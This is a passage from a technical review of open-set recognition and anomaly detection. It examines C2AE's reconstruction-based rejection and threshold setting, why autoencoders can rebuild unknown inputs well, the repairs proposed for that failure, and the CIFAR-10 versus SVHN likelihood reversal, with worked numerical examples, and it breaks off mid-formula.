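At test time the right label is unknown, so C2AE decodes the code once for each of the k known classes, measures the error each time, and compares the smallest error with a threshold. Oza and Patel call this k-inference. The table shows made-up errors for three images, averaged over pixels, with the digits 0, 1 and 4 as the known classes.

| Test image | Label "0" | Label "1" | Label "4" | Smallest error |
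|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 4 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| A 7 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| A 4 in an unusual style | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With a threshold of 0.18, C2AE accepts the ordinary 4 and rejects the 7. It also rejects the unusual 4, even though that image fits one label much better than the others, by 0.08, which is a sign that it belongs to a known class. The rule doesn't use this gap, because it only compares the smallest error with a threshold that is the same for every image.

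C2AE also takes the class of an accepted image from the frozen classifier, not from the reconstruction errors. If the classifier classified the ordinary 4 as a 1, C2AE would accept the image because it reconstructs well under the label "4", but would then report the class as "1".

The reconstruction of the 7 depends on its code. If the encoder has discarded the bar across the top, the label "1" agrees with the code, and the decoder produces something like a 1. C2AE compares this image with the original pixels, which still contain the bar, so the bar adds to the error. This is an advantage over methods that use only a classifier's output. If the code resembles none of the known digits' codes, the decoder receives a kind of input that was absent from its training. Oza and Patel expect a poor reconstruction under every label, but the loss guarantees this only for codes of known classes.

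The procedure is slow when there are many classes. With 1,000 known classes, C2AE would run its decoder 1,000 times for each image, and Oza and Patel acknowledge the increased test time.

### Setting the threshold without unknown images

C2AE also uses wrong labels to set its rejection threshold. After training, it rebuilds every training image under its right label and under one wrong label, and records the match error for the first and the non-match error for the second. The match errors stand in for the errors of known test images and the non-match errors for those of unknown ones, so no examples of unknown classes are needed. On SVHN, Oza and Patel found that the two sets of training errors were distributed similarly to the errors of known and unknown test images.

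The threshold should fall where the largest match errors overlap the smallest non-match errors. Only the tails of the two distributions matter there, and C2AE fits a generalized Pareto distribution to each. Extreme value theory recommends this family for the amount w by which a quantity exceeds a high cut-off u:

G(w) = 1 − (1 + ζw/μ)^(−1/ζ),

where μ sets the scale and ζ the shape. When ζ is zero, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−w/μ). To choose u, C2AE looks at the average excess over each candidate cut-off, which changes linearly with the cut-off where the Pareto form fits. It reverses the sign of the non-match errors before fitting, because their relevant tail is on the left.

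The threshold τ is the value that minimises the expected share of mistakes,

(1 − p_u) P(match error > τ) + p_u P(non-match error < τ),

where p_u is the assumed share of unknown images. (The paper prints the second inequality the wrong way round, although the next line of its derivation agrees with this version.)

Suppose both fits in the example have ζ = 0 and, for simplicity, describe all the errors, not just the tails. Let P(match error > τ) = exp(−(τ − 0.10)/0.02) and P(non-match error < τ) = exp(−(0.30 − τ)/0.04). With p_u = 0.5, the sum is smallest at τ = 0.176, which rounds to the 0.18 used above. C2AE would then reject 2% of known images and miss 4.5% of mismatches. With p_u = 0.067, τ rises to 0.211, and C2AE would reject only 0.4% of known images but miss 11% of mismatches. It would also accept the 7 in the table.

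The estimate for unknowns is too optimistic because each non-match error comes from a single wrong label. C2AE decodes the 7 under three wrong labels and keeps the smallest error, so it accepts the 7 if any of the three errors falls below τ. If each error had an independent 4.5% chance of falling below τ, the 7 would be accepted 13% of the time. With 20 known classes, as in TinyImageNet, an unknown would be accepted 60% of the time. The errors of a single image are probably correlated, so the true rates would be lower, but they would still rise with the number of classes.

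### The assumed share of unknowns

In their experiment on faces, Oza and Patel set p_u to half the openness of the test, reasoning that unknown images become more likely as unknown classes are added. They define openness as

O = 1 − √(2 N_train / (N_test + N_target)),

where N_train is the number of classes in training, N_test the number that appear in the test, and N_target the number that the system must recognise. This differs from the definition that Neal and colleagues use. For six known and four unknown classes it gives 1 − √(12/16) = 0.134, so p_u would be 0.067, the lower value in the example.

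Nobody can calculate this for a deployed system, because the number of unknown classes it will encounter isn't known in advance. Even that number wouldn't determine how often those classes appear. CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in each class, so 40% of the images in the six-and-four benchmark come from unknown classes, six times the share that the rule assumes. Openness is also a poor guide to difficulty, and *Open-Set Recognition* finds that the choice of unknown classes affects performance much more than openness does.

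Setting p_u from the openness may matter little in practice. On the face data, it gave only a marginal improvement over a fixed value of 0.5. An operator could also raise p_u if accepting an unknown image would be the worse error, or lower it if rejecting a known one would be.

### Faces and the effect of the non-match loss

The face photographs come from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Oza and Patel used 12 people with more than 50 photographs each as the known classes, training on 80% of these photographs and testing on the rest. They added between 18 and 5,705 other people as unknowns, starting with those who had the most photographs. Because all the images come from one collection, there are fewer low-level shortcuts for telling known people from unknown ones.

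C2AE had a higher F-measure than its three competitors and stayed relatively stable as openness rose to 93%. DOC, a network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, did well at low openness, but its score fell sharply once openness passed 50%. Two older methods, one based on support vector machines and the other on sparse representations, started below DOC but declined less and ended above it. Oza and Patel gave both older methods the features from C2AE's encoder, which makes the comparison fairer.

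They also tested C2AE by adding its parts in stages. A softmax threshold of 0.5 performed worst. Adding a decoder trained with only the match loss helped, but the F-measure still fell rapidly as the number of unknown people grew. Training the decoder with the non-match loss as well made the F-measure much more stable. Adding the Pareto fits improved the results further.

The versions also differ in their thresholds, so this result may not mean that the non-match loss is essential. The match-only version rejected an image if its error exceeded 95% of the largest error in training. A single badly rebuilt training face could therefore make the threshold far too high. If most training errors were below 0.3 and one was 0.6, the threshold would be 0.57. Oza and Patel attribute the decline to this heuristic.

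The F-measure adds to the difficulty because it depends on precision, which falls as the number of unknown photographs grows, even if the detector's ability to tell known from unknown hasn't changed. A detector that wrongly accepts 10% of unknown photographs makes 20 errors among 200 and 500 among 5,000. Comparing AUROCs with and without the non-match loss would have avoided both problems, but the face experiment reports only F-measures. The experiment shows that wrong-label errors help in setting a threshold, but not whether training on wrong labels improves the ranking of images.

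### Two very different sets of results

Oza and Patel reported AUROCs for the complete method on the common benchmark. They used networks similar to those in Neal and colleagues' 2018 paper and took the figures for competing methods from that paper. The last column of the table gives later figures for C2AE, listed in *Conditional Variational Capsule Network for Open Set Recognition* (Guo, Camporese and colleagues, 2021).

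| Setting | Softmax | Counterfactual images | C2AE, original | C2AE, later figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.989 | – |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.699 | 0.895 | 0.711 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.838 | 0.955 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.827 | 0.937 | 0.803 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.586 | 0.748 | 0.581 |

In the original results, C2AE scores 0.196 higher than counterfactual images on CIFAR-10 but gains almost nothing on MNIST, where Oza and Patel note that scores are nearly saturated. This is surprising for a method based on reconstruction, because photographs are harder than digits to rebuild from a short code, especially when the encoder has learned only to classify.

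Nearly all of C2AE's gain disappears in the later figures. It is within 0.006 of the softmax threshold on four of the five settings, and 0.034 above it on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues write that they copied these figures from *Generative-Discriminative Feature Representations for Open-Set Recognition* (Perera, Morariu and colleagues, 2020), and that C2AE's code was no longer available, although the original paper gives an address for it. Vishal Patel co-wrote both the 2020 paper and *C2AE*, so the drop is unlikely to be due to an outsider misunderstanding the method.

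The choice of classes may explain some of the difference. Guo and colleagues report that AUROC on CIFAR-10 can range from 0.77 to 0.87 depending on which classes are known, and they describe serious reproducibility problems in the field. But a range of 0.10 between single splits is unlikely to produce a difference of 0.184 between averages over five splits. The CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 figures are less informative because, according to Guo and colleagues, the 2020 paper drew its unknowns from vehicle classes, which resemble the known ones.

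Perera and colleagues' own method indirectly supports the lower figures for C2AE. It feeds the classifier both the image and its reconstruction, so that the network can learn which differences matter, and adds a self-supervised task. They claim state-of-the-art results, and in Guo and colleagues' table the method scores 0.831 on CIFAR-10 and 0.657 on TinyImageNet. Neither score would have been state of the art if C2AE had reached 0.895 and 0.748 on the same splits.

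The original figures seem to have stayed in use. *A novel network training approach for open set image recognition* (2021) describes C2AE's performance as close to that of its own method, OSRNet, on several datasets. OSRNet's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is between 0.82 and 0.93, depending on its auxiliary training data, so the description fits C2AE's original figure of 0.895 much better than 0.711.

C2AE looks stronger when the unknowns come from other datasets. Guo and colleagues also copied F1 scores for it on the cropped and resized ImageNet and LSUN images that Yoshihashi and colleagues used to test CROSR. C2AE scored between 0.783 and 0.837, compared with 0.720 to 0.749 for CROSR and 0.639 to 0.653 for a softmax threshold. On the later figures, then, C2AE is far better than softmax at rejecting images from another collection, but hardly better at rejecting new classes from the same one. A detector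 that responded mainly to low-level image statistics would produce this pattern. The comparison is imperfect because it sets F1 against AUROC, and because a bedroom differs from a car in content as well as texture. Still, it counts against the view that label conditioning made reconstruction error a measure of semantic novelty.

### Keeping everything except the class

Given a wrong label, C2AE's decoder is trained to produce an unrelated image, so the reconstruction error includes differences that have nothing to do with class. For example, if the input is a white 7 on a blue background from SVHN and the decoder produces a typical house number on grey, the background contributes much of the error. Comparing the input with a white 1 on the same blue background would be more informative, because only the shape of the digit would differ.

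Yue, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition*, try to generate that picture. They assume that an image depends only on its class Y and its sample attributes Z, such as colour, background and viewpoint. An encoder infers Z from the test image. A decoder then combines this Z with each known label in turn to generate the image as it would look if it belonged to that class. Like C2AE, the system uses the smallest error across the known classes, and it rejects the test image if its Euclidean distance from the nearest generated version exceeds a threshold.

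The difficulty lies in making the decoder use the label. If Z held the full image, the decoder could ignore Y and return the original under every label, for unknown classes as well as known ones. Yue and colleagues therefore train Z with a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a heavier penalty on the code, which limits what Z can hold. They also add a contrastive loss,

L_Y = −log [exp(−d_y) / Σ_j exp(−d_j)],

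where d_j is the distance between the training image and its version under label j, and y is the right label. With three classes and a distance of 1 under every label, the loss is log 3, or 1.10. If the distances under the two wrong labels grow to 3, it falls to 0.24. The decoder thus has to make wrong-label versions differ from the original, but no unrelated image serves as their target. A further loss, of the kind used in GANs, pushes the decoder towards realistic output.

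Yue and colleagues call a generated image faithful if it lies within the space of real images. They prove that generation is faithful if and only if Z and Y are disentangled as groups, meaning that one can change without affecting the other. The theorem doesn't show that training achieves this separation. For an unknown class, the separation may fail because the encoder stores the bar of the 7 in Z, as if it were part of the handwriting style. The decoder could then reproduce the bar under the label "1", and the distance would be small.

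The generated digits suggest some success. On SVHN, they keep the colours of the digit and its background better than those from an ordinary generative method. Yue and colleagues also show unseen digits, a 0 and a 9, which the ordinary method rebuilds closely and theirs turns into known digits.

Yue and colleagues' method made modest gains. Its F1, averaged over five splits, was 0.914 on MNIST, 0.793 on SVHN and 0.726 on CIFAR-10, while the best of three competing methods scored 0.890, 0.780 and 0.714. Those three were softmax, OpenMax and CGDL, a variational autoencoder with a separate Gaussian for each known class. The largest gain was on CIFAR+50, from 0.710 to 0.746. The method beat all three on every split. It used CGDL to label the images it accepted, so its advantage over CGDL comes from better rejection. Yue and colleagues did not compare it with C2AE.

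Yue and colleagues admit that the images generated for CIFAR-10 don't make visual sense. They instead show heat maps of the regions a classifier relies on, and argue that pixel distances still separate known from unknown classes. The F1 scores give that claim a little support. But if the image generated under the label "cat" doesn't look like a cat, a large distance between it and the original is weak evidence that the original shows something else.

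## How an autoencoder rebuilds things it has never seen

An ordinary autoencoder has nothing like C2AE's wrong labels, so a detector built on one has to assume that it rebuilds unknown classes badly. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that this assumption is false for linear autoencoders and find counterexamples in non-linear ones. They study anomaly detection, in which a detector learns from "normal" data and doesn't need to tell classes apart. Normal data correspond to the known classes of open-set recognition.

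### Zero error at any distance

The proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the d directions along which the data vary most. Let the columns of V_d be these directions, as unit vectors at right angles to each other, so that V_dᵀV_d is the identity matrix. PCA encodes a data point x, written as a row and measured from the mean, as z = xV_d, and decodes it as x̂ = zV_dᵀ. Now take any d numbers c and form the point a = cV_dᵀ. Its reconstruction is

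aV_dV_dᵀ = cV_dᵀV_dV_dᵀ = cV_dᵀ = a,

so its error is exactly zero, whatever c is. Making c larger moves a along the learned subspace. If a starts at the edge of the projected data and moves outwards, its distance from every training point grows without limit.

A linear autoencoder trained to the best solution behaves in the same way. Its encoder is V_dC and its decoder is C⁻¹V_dᵀ, for some invertible matrix C. C cancels in their product, leaving V_dV_dᵀ. The bias terms only subtract the mean and add it back.

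For example, suppose the training data fill the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the code is a single number. The learned direction is (1, 1)/√2. The point (100, 100) has the code 200/√2 = 141.4, which the decoder turns back into (100, 100). The error is zero, although the nearest training point is 140 away. The point (1, 0) is only 0.71 from the nearest training point, but its code, 0.71, decodes to (0.5, 0.5), which gives a squared error of 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 would reject (1, 0) and accept (100, 100). If the training points were scattered slightly around the diagonal, they would all have small errors, and a remote point exactly on the learned line would be rated more normal than any of them because its error would be zero.

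### What happens in non-linear networks

Most modern autoencoders use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bouman and Heskes point out that a ReLU network can solve the diagonal example with the same weights as PCA, plus a bias that keeps the code positive for all the training data. This network also rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly. They show that such a network exists for one simple dataset, but not that training generally leads to one.

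Bouman and Heskes argue, with some experiments, that autoencoders can also rebuild unfamiliar inputs in other kinds of data. Far enough from the training data in a given direction, no ReLU switches on or off any more, so the network acts as a linear map and, like PCA, can have low errors along a line. If the encoder and decoder don't match perfectly there, the error eventually grows.

They tested this on points in the plane, using networks with layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units. Each cluster had 100 points drawn from a Gaussian. A third dataset followed a parabola with added noise, and for this they also trained a larger network, with layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2 units. The last layer was always linear. They counted a mean squared error below 0.1 as near-perfect.

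| Training data | Activation | Low errors away from the data |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | ReLU | Well outside the cluster |
| Parabola | ReLU | In larger areas beyond the data, with both networks |
| Two clusters | ReLU | Between the clusters |
| One cluster | Sigmoid | None; low errors end near the outermost points |
| Two clusters | Sigmoid | In a band between the clusters |

With one cluster and ReLUs, the reconstruction error was lower in the outside region than in much of the area the data occupied. Sigmoid units prevented low errors beyond the data, because they level off for large inputs and so their output cannot follow a point that moves far away. They did not prevent low errors between the clusters.

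For images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on a few MNIST digits. It had two layers on each side of a two-number code. It used ReLUs except at the connections to the code, which were linear, and in the final layer, which was a sigmoid. They decoded a grid of codes into images, passed each image through the autoencoder, and looked for images with low reconstruction error.

After training on the digits 4, 5 and 7, they found a low-error region outside the training codes. An image decoded from this region shared some features with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the smallest error for any training image was 8.47. With 0 and 1 as the known digits, an image from between the two classes mixed features of both and had an error of 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61 for the training images. A third region, at the edge of the codes for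 1, decoded to a slanted 1. A detector should accept that image, so low error outside the training codes can be a useful generalisation.

These images came from a search through the decoder's outputs, so they don't show how often an unknown digit would escape detection. The low-error regions depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. A developer who has no examples of unknown classes can't tell which kind of network they have trained.

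### Real digits that escape

In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the network for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven digits. Its AUROC was 0.866, so the reconstruction error separated most real unknowns from knowns despite the images that Bouman and Heskes found. Some digits were much harder to detect than others. With a code of nine numbers, the autoencoder rebuilt the 1 well but had large errors on the 8.

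Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, held out each MNIST digit in turn and trained an autoencoder on the other nine. Its AUROC was 0.902 when 8 was held out, but 0.537 for 9, 0.542 for 7 and 0.131, far below chance, for 1. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network rebuilds these digits from parts of others, since a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. This may not fully explain the result for 1, because simple images tend to have low reconstruction errors whatever they show.

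### Copying, extrapolation and interpolation

One explanation is that the network learns to copy its input. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "identical shortcut". Its example is a single layer y = xw + b, where w is a square matrix. Minimising the error on known data can push w towards the identity matrix and b towards zero, and the layer then copies unknown data too.

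You et al. also trained three kinds of network to rebuild image features from 15 categories of industrial products. The training error kept falling, but after a while the networks became worse at detecting defects. When they trained a separate network of the simplest kind for each category, detection kept improving. They conclude that networks are more likely to learn to copy their input when the normal data are more varied. This could be a problem for open-set recognition with many known classes.

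Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reply that a small enough code rules out copying. Suppose that linear layers compress D features to d numbers and expand them again. Copying requires the product of their weight matrices, W₁W₂, to equal the D × D identity matrix. That gives D² equations in 2Dd unknowns, and Cai and colleagues infer that copying is impossible if d < D/2. A simpler argument shows that no code with d < D can copy every possible feature vector, because the product has rank at most d and the identity has rank D.

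The reply is correct, but reconstruction error can still fail. In the diagonal example, the network encodes two coordinates as one number and doesn't just copy its input, since it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). It still rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly. Bouman and Heskes chose a code of two numbers for MNIST partly to exclude copying. Cai and colleagues themselves acknowledge that an autoencoder with a small code can still rebuild some abnormal regions.

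Worsening detection during training also doesn't prove that a network has learned to copy. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained an autoencoder for jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at CERN. The network compressed eight measurements to six numbers, so it couldn't copy every input. Its AUROC for detecting simulated jets from hypothetical new particles still rose at first and then fell to about 0.5. Reducing the code to two numbers made no real difference.

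Bouman and Heskes instead attribute the failures to extrapolation, in which the learned surface continues beyond the data, and interpolation, in which it fills the gap between classes. Yamaç and colleagues treat both as one fault, which is that the network can output images outside the known classes. Suppose images have three pixels, and the two known classes are the points (t, 0, 0) and the points (0, t, 0), with t between 0 and 1. A linear autoencoder that rebuilds both classes must rebuild the whole plane containing them. It therefore gives zero error to (100, 0, 0), far beyond the first class, and to (0.5, 0.5, 0), between the two. A non-linear network could restrict itself to the two classes, but doing so wouldn't lower the reconstruction loss.

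A code of one number would make that plane impossible to learn, but it would also stop the linear network from rebuilding both known classes, so the right size is a compromise. In Cai and colleagues' tests on one set of chest X-rays, shrinking the code from 128 numbers to 4 raised the AUROC from 0.605 to 0.729, but shrinking it further to 1 lowered the AUROC to 0.665. For a set of brain scans, the best size was 32. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of medical detectors, notes that researchers still find the best size from test results, which requires examples of the anomalies. In *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022), however, Yong and Brintrup got better results on several tasks from autoencoders without any compression.

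Contaminated training data can cause a different failure. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) found in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* that an autoencoder gradually learns to rebuild the anomalies in its training set, even when they make up only a small share of it.

### Adding distance in latent space

If a remote point can have zero error, an obvious remedy is to measure how remote its code is. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, add this measure to the reconstruction error:

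score(x) = α D_M(z) + β ‖error‖, with D_M(z) = √((z − μ) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)ᵀ).

‖error‖ is the reconstruction loss, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training codes. When the code is a single number, the Mahalanobis distance D_M is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The weights α and β put the two terms on a similar scale.

If the training data are spread evenly along the diagonal, their codes have a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.41. The code of (100, 100) is about 345 standard deviations from the mean, so the distance term in the new score easily rejects it. The code of (1, 0) is exactly at the mean, but the reconstruction term catches this point because its reconstruction error is large.

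Denouden and colleagues tested the score on MNIST with one digit at a time as the known class. At the code size that worked best for reconstruction error, the combined score raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits, including from 0.778 to 0.836 for the digit 8. For the digit 5, it lowered the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802, though with a larger code the combined score's AUROC reached 0.944.

The repair deals with extrapolation but can make interpolation worse. Suppose two known classes have codes near −1 and +1. The overall mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1, so known images have a distance of about 1, while an image whose code is halfway between the classes has a distance of 0. Denouden and colleagues left multiple known classes to future work. CROSR avoids this problem by measuring distance from each class's mean, which requires class labels. Even then, an unknown whose code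 falls among those of a known class would go undetected if the decoder also rebuilt it well.

### Decoding only from stored codes

MemAE, which Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, restricts what the decoder receives. Training fills a memory with N codes m_1, …, m_N that represent typical patterns in the known data. The encoder's code z serves only to look up similar entries, and the decoder receives the mixture

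ẑ = Σ_i w_i m_i,

where the weights w_i are positive or zero, add up to one, and are larger for entries more similar to z. MemAE sets very small weights to zero and rescales the rest, because a mixture of many entries could reproduce an unknown.

Since the weights add up to one, the mixture must stay within the region spanned by the stored codes. If these codes lie between those of (0, 0) and (1, 1), the decoder in the diagonal example cannot output anything beyond (1, 1), so (100, 100) gets a very large error. But the mixture can still fall between two stored codes. An equal mix of a code for 0 and a code for 1 is allowed under the limit on small weights because it uses only two entries, and the decoder may turn it into a hybrid like those Bouman and Heskes found.

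Gong and colleagues' image tests again used one known class at a time, which avoids mixtures of classes. Given a 9, a MemAE trained on 5s produced a 5, as intended, while an ordinary autoencoder rebuilt the 9. Using a MemAE instead of an ordinary autoencoder raised the average AUROC from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10, which is still poor.

Yoon and colleagues point out that the memory can also harm the reconstruction of known images. Cai and colleagues compared MemAE with a plain autoencoder, using codes of 16 numbers. MemAE did slightly better on two sets of chest X-rays but worse on two sets of brain scans, scoring 0.639 on one of the brain scan sets against the plain autoencoder's 0.826.

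### Raising the error where there are no data

Yoon and colleagues' normalized autoencoder changes the training objective. It turns the reconstruction error ℓ(x) into a probability density,

p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Ω,

where T is a constant and Ω is the integral of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over all possible inputs. Training maximises the density of the known images. Because the total probability is fixed at one, a low error anywhere else takes probability away from them. In the diagonal example, zero error along an endless line would make Ω infinite, so the model would not define a probability distribution at all.

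Nobody can compute Ω directly for images, but training needs only its gradient. Each step lowers the error on training images and raises it on samples drawn from the model's own density, which are inputs that the autoencoder currently rebuilds well. To find them, the sampler starts from decoder outputs with low error and takes small, noisy steps towards still lower error. This resembles Bouman and Heskes's search for badly behaved regions, except that training then corrects the regions it finds. The method addresses both extrapolation and interpolation. On points drawn from eight separate clusters in the plane, an ordinary autoencoder had low errors in the gaps between clusters, while the normalized version's density closely matched the data.

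When Yoon and colleagues held out one MNIST digit at a time, their method raised the average AUROC from the ordinary autoencoder's 0.677 to 0.955. The AUROC rose from 0.131 to 0.919 for an unknown 1, and from 0.537 to 0.934 for an unknown 9. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the other two repairs, because nine known classes leave plenty of room for interpolation. But the result depends on the sampler. When the search started from training images instead, the average was 0.679, almost the same as the ordinary autoencoder's, presumably because the search never reached the distant regions that needed correction.

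The CMS Collaboration found further problems when it applied the method to particle jets. Once the error on training data reached its minimum, training could still lower the loss by raising the error on samples, and both errors eventually grew out of control. A modified loss, log cosh(E₊ − E₋), prevented this by keeping the average error on training data, E₊, close to the average error on samples, E₋. Detection improved for about 4,000 passes through the data, then deteriorated as the region of low error spread beyond the training data, even though the two averages stayed equal.

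To fix this, the collaboration minimises the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the samples would have to move for their distribution to match that of the training data. Detection was then best when this distance was smallest, so developers could choose when to stop training without any examples of unknowns. Training could take up to ten times as long, and the tests used eight measurements per jet, far fewer than the number of pixels in even a small image.

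Even a perfectly trained normalized autoencoder would score an image by how common its pixel patterns are in the training data. Like C2AE, it could reject a known 4 written in an unusual style, and it would accept an unknown character that looked like a common 4.

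## Simple images and the CIFAR-10 versus SVHN reversal

Many generative models, like the normalized autoencoder, assign every image a probability density, called its likelihood. Detecting unknowns by rejecting images with low likelihood can fail badly. Models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles give higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

### The experiment

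Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a VAE, a PixelCNN and a Glow model on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN predicts pixel values one at a time, each from the ones before it. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns an image into a code of the same size and can compute the image's likelihood exactly.

The usual unit is bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, here 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. Glow averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on SVHN, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for SVHN, so a few outliers don't explain the difference. PixelCNN and the VAE also gave SVHN higher likelihoods.

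Other pairs of datasets behaved similarly. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) averaged 2.96 bits per dimension on clothing and 1.83 on MNIST digits. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to their training data. Averaging five Glow models made no difference, and the ordering held throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

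Swapping the datasets removes the reversal. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured an AUROC of 0.055 for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, and 0.991 for one trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. The first figure is far below chance because the model separates the two datasets well but usually gives SVHN images the higher likelihood. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduced the reversal with Glow and found it strongest when the training images are more complex than the unknowns.

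### The explanation from mean and variance

Nalisnick and colleagues approximate log p(x) by a quadratic around the average image x₀, which they take to be the same for both datasets. The expected gap is then

E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, and each Σ is the covariance matrix of a dataset's pixel values. If log p curves downwards around x₀, the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood.

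A flow's likelihood is the density of the code multiplied by a volume term, which measures how much the network stretches space around the image. For a simplified Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, the gap becomes

(12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²) / 2σ².

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over pixels. The a's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the code distribution. Since squares can't be negative, no choice of weights can make the gap negative. Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with a similar mean and a smaller variance. This also explains the asymmetry, because CIFAR-10 has the larger variance when SVHN is the training set. Fading images towards grey raised their likelihood, as the theory predicts.

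The derivation doesn't cover ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies between images. In that model, SVHN's codes had slightly lower density than CIFAR-10's, but its higher volume terms outweighed this difference.

The variance of individual pixels can't be the whole explanation either. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) tested a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 on 12 datasets, including two artificial ones. In one, every pixel value is independent random noise, and in the other, a single random colour fills each image. Any given pixel has the same mean and variance in both sets, and this variance is larger than in CIFAR-10. Yet the single-colour images had the highest likelihood of the 12 datasets and the noise had the lowest. The two sets differ only in how pixels relate to one another. The general formula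 allows for this through the covariances in Σ, but the simplified version leaves them out.

### How likelihood relates to reconstruction error

In a VAE, the likelihood and the reconstruction error are closely connected. Training raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is an average over codes z drawn from the encoder's output distribution q, and it measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image from them. If the decoder treats each pixel as Gaussian around its rebuilt value x̂, with a fixed variance s², then

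log p(x | z) = −‖x − x̂‖² / 2s² + constant,

which is the squared reconstruction error with its sign reversed and a change of scale. The second term is the penalty on the code, which grows as q moves away from the standard normal distribution p(z). (A diffusion model has a related bound, built from denoising errors.)

An autoencoder's reconstruction error has no such penalty. The point (100, 100), which a linear autoencoder rebuilt perfectly in an earlier example, would have a very low likelihood under a VAE because its code is far from zero. The VAEs in the experiment also predicted a full distribution for each pixel instead of using a fixed variance, so they could gain likelihood by predicting more concentrated distributions in flat regions. The analogy fails altogether for Glow, because inverting its code recovers any image exactly and its reconstruction error is always zero. The reversal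 in Glow therefore doesn't prove that a detector based on reconstruction error would fail on the same datasets.

There is separate evidence that reconstruction can fail in a similar way. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) trained a VAE on images of clothing and found that it reconstructed handwritten digits about as well as clothing.

### A flat image and a textured one

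Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a decoder can reproduce only the average brightness of each 2 × 2 block of pixels. It reconstructs a flat grey image at 0.5 perfectly. A fine checkerboard of 0.3 and 0.7 also averages 0.5 in every block, so the decoder produces the same flat grey. Every pixel is then off by 0.2, which gives a mean squared error of 0.04.

Now take a house number painted at 0.7 on a wall at 0.3. The decoder loses detail only in blocks that contain an edge. If an edge runs through the middle of one block in eight, the mean squared error is 0.04/8 = 0.005. A detector trained on animals with coats as finely textured as the checkerboard would give the house number a lower rejection score than another animal of the same kind.

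Real autoencoders have a similar tendency. Photographs vary most in broad patterns of light and dark, so PCA keeps these first and drops fine texture. Smooth images also tend to get higher likelihoods. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 0.589 bits per dimension to a uniform grey image and 15.8 to random noise, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood.

### Correcting for file size

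Serrà and colleagues propose that a model's likelihood mostly reflects how complex an image is. In one test, they averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose steadily.

Their measure of complexity, L(x), is the size of the losslessly compressed image file in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. The calculation pools all the datasets, including noise and single-colour images, so the correlation within an ordinary photograph collection may be weaker. But file size gives nearly the same result as likelihood when SVHN is the unknown dataset. Rejecting images with large PNG files had an AUROC of 0.077, and rejecting images with low likelihood under Glow had an AUROC of 0.083.

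The corrected score subtracts the file size:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

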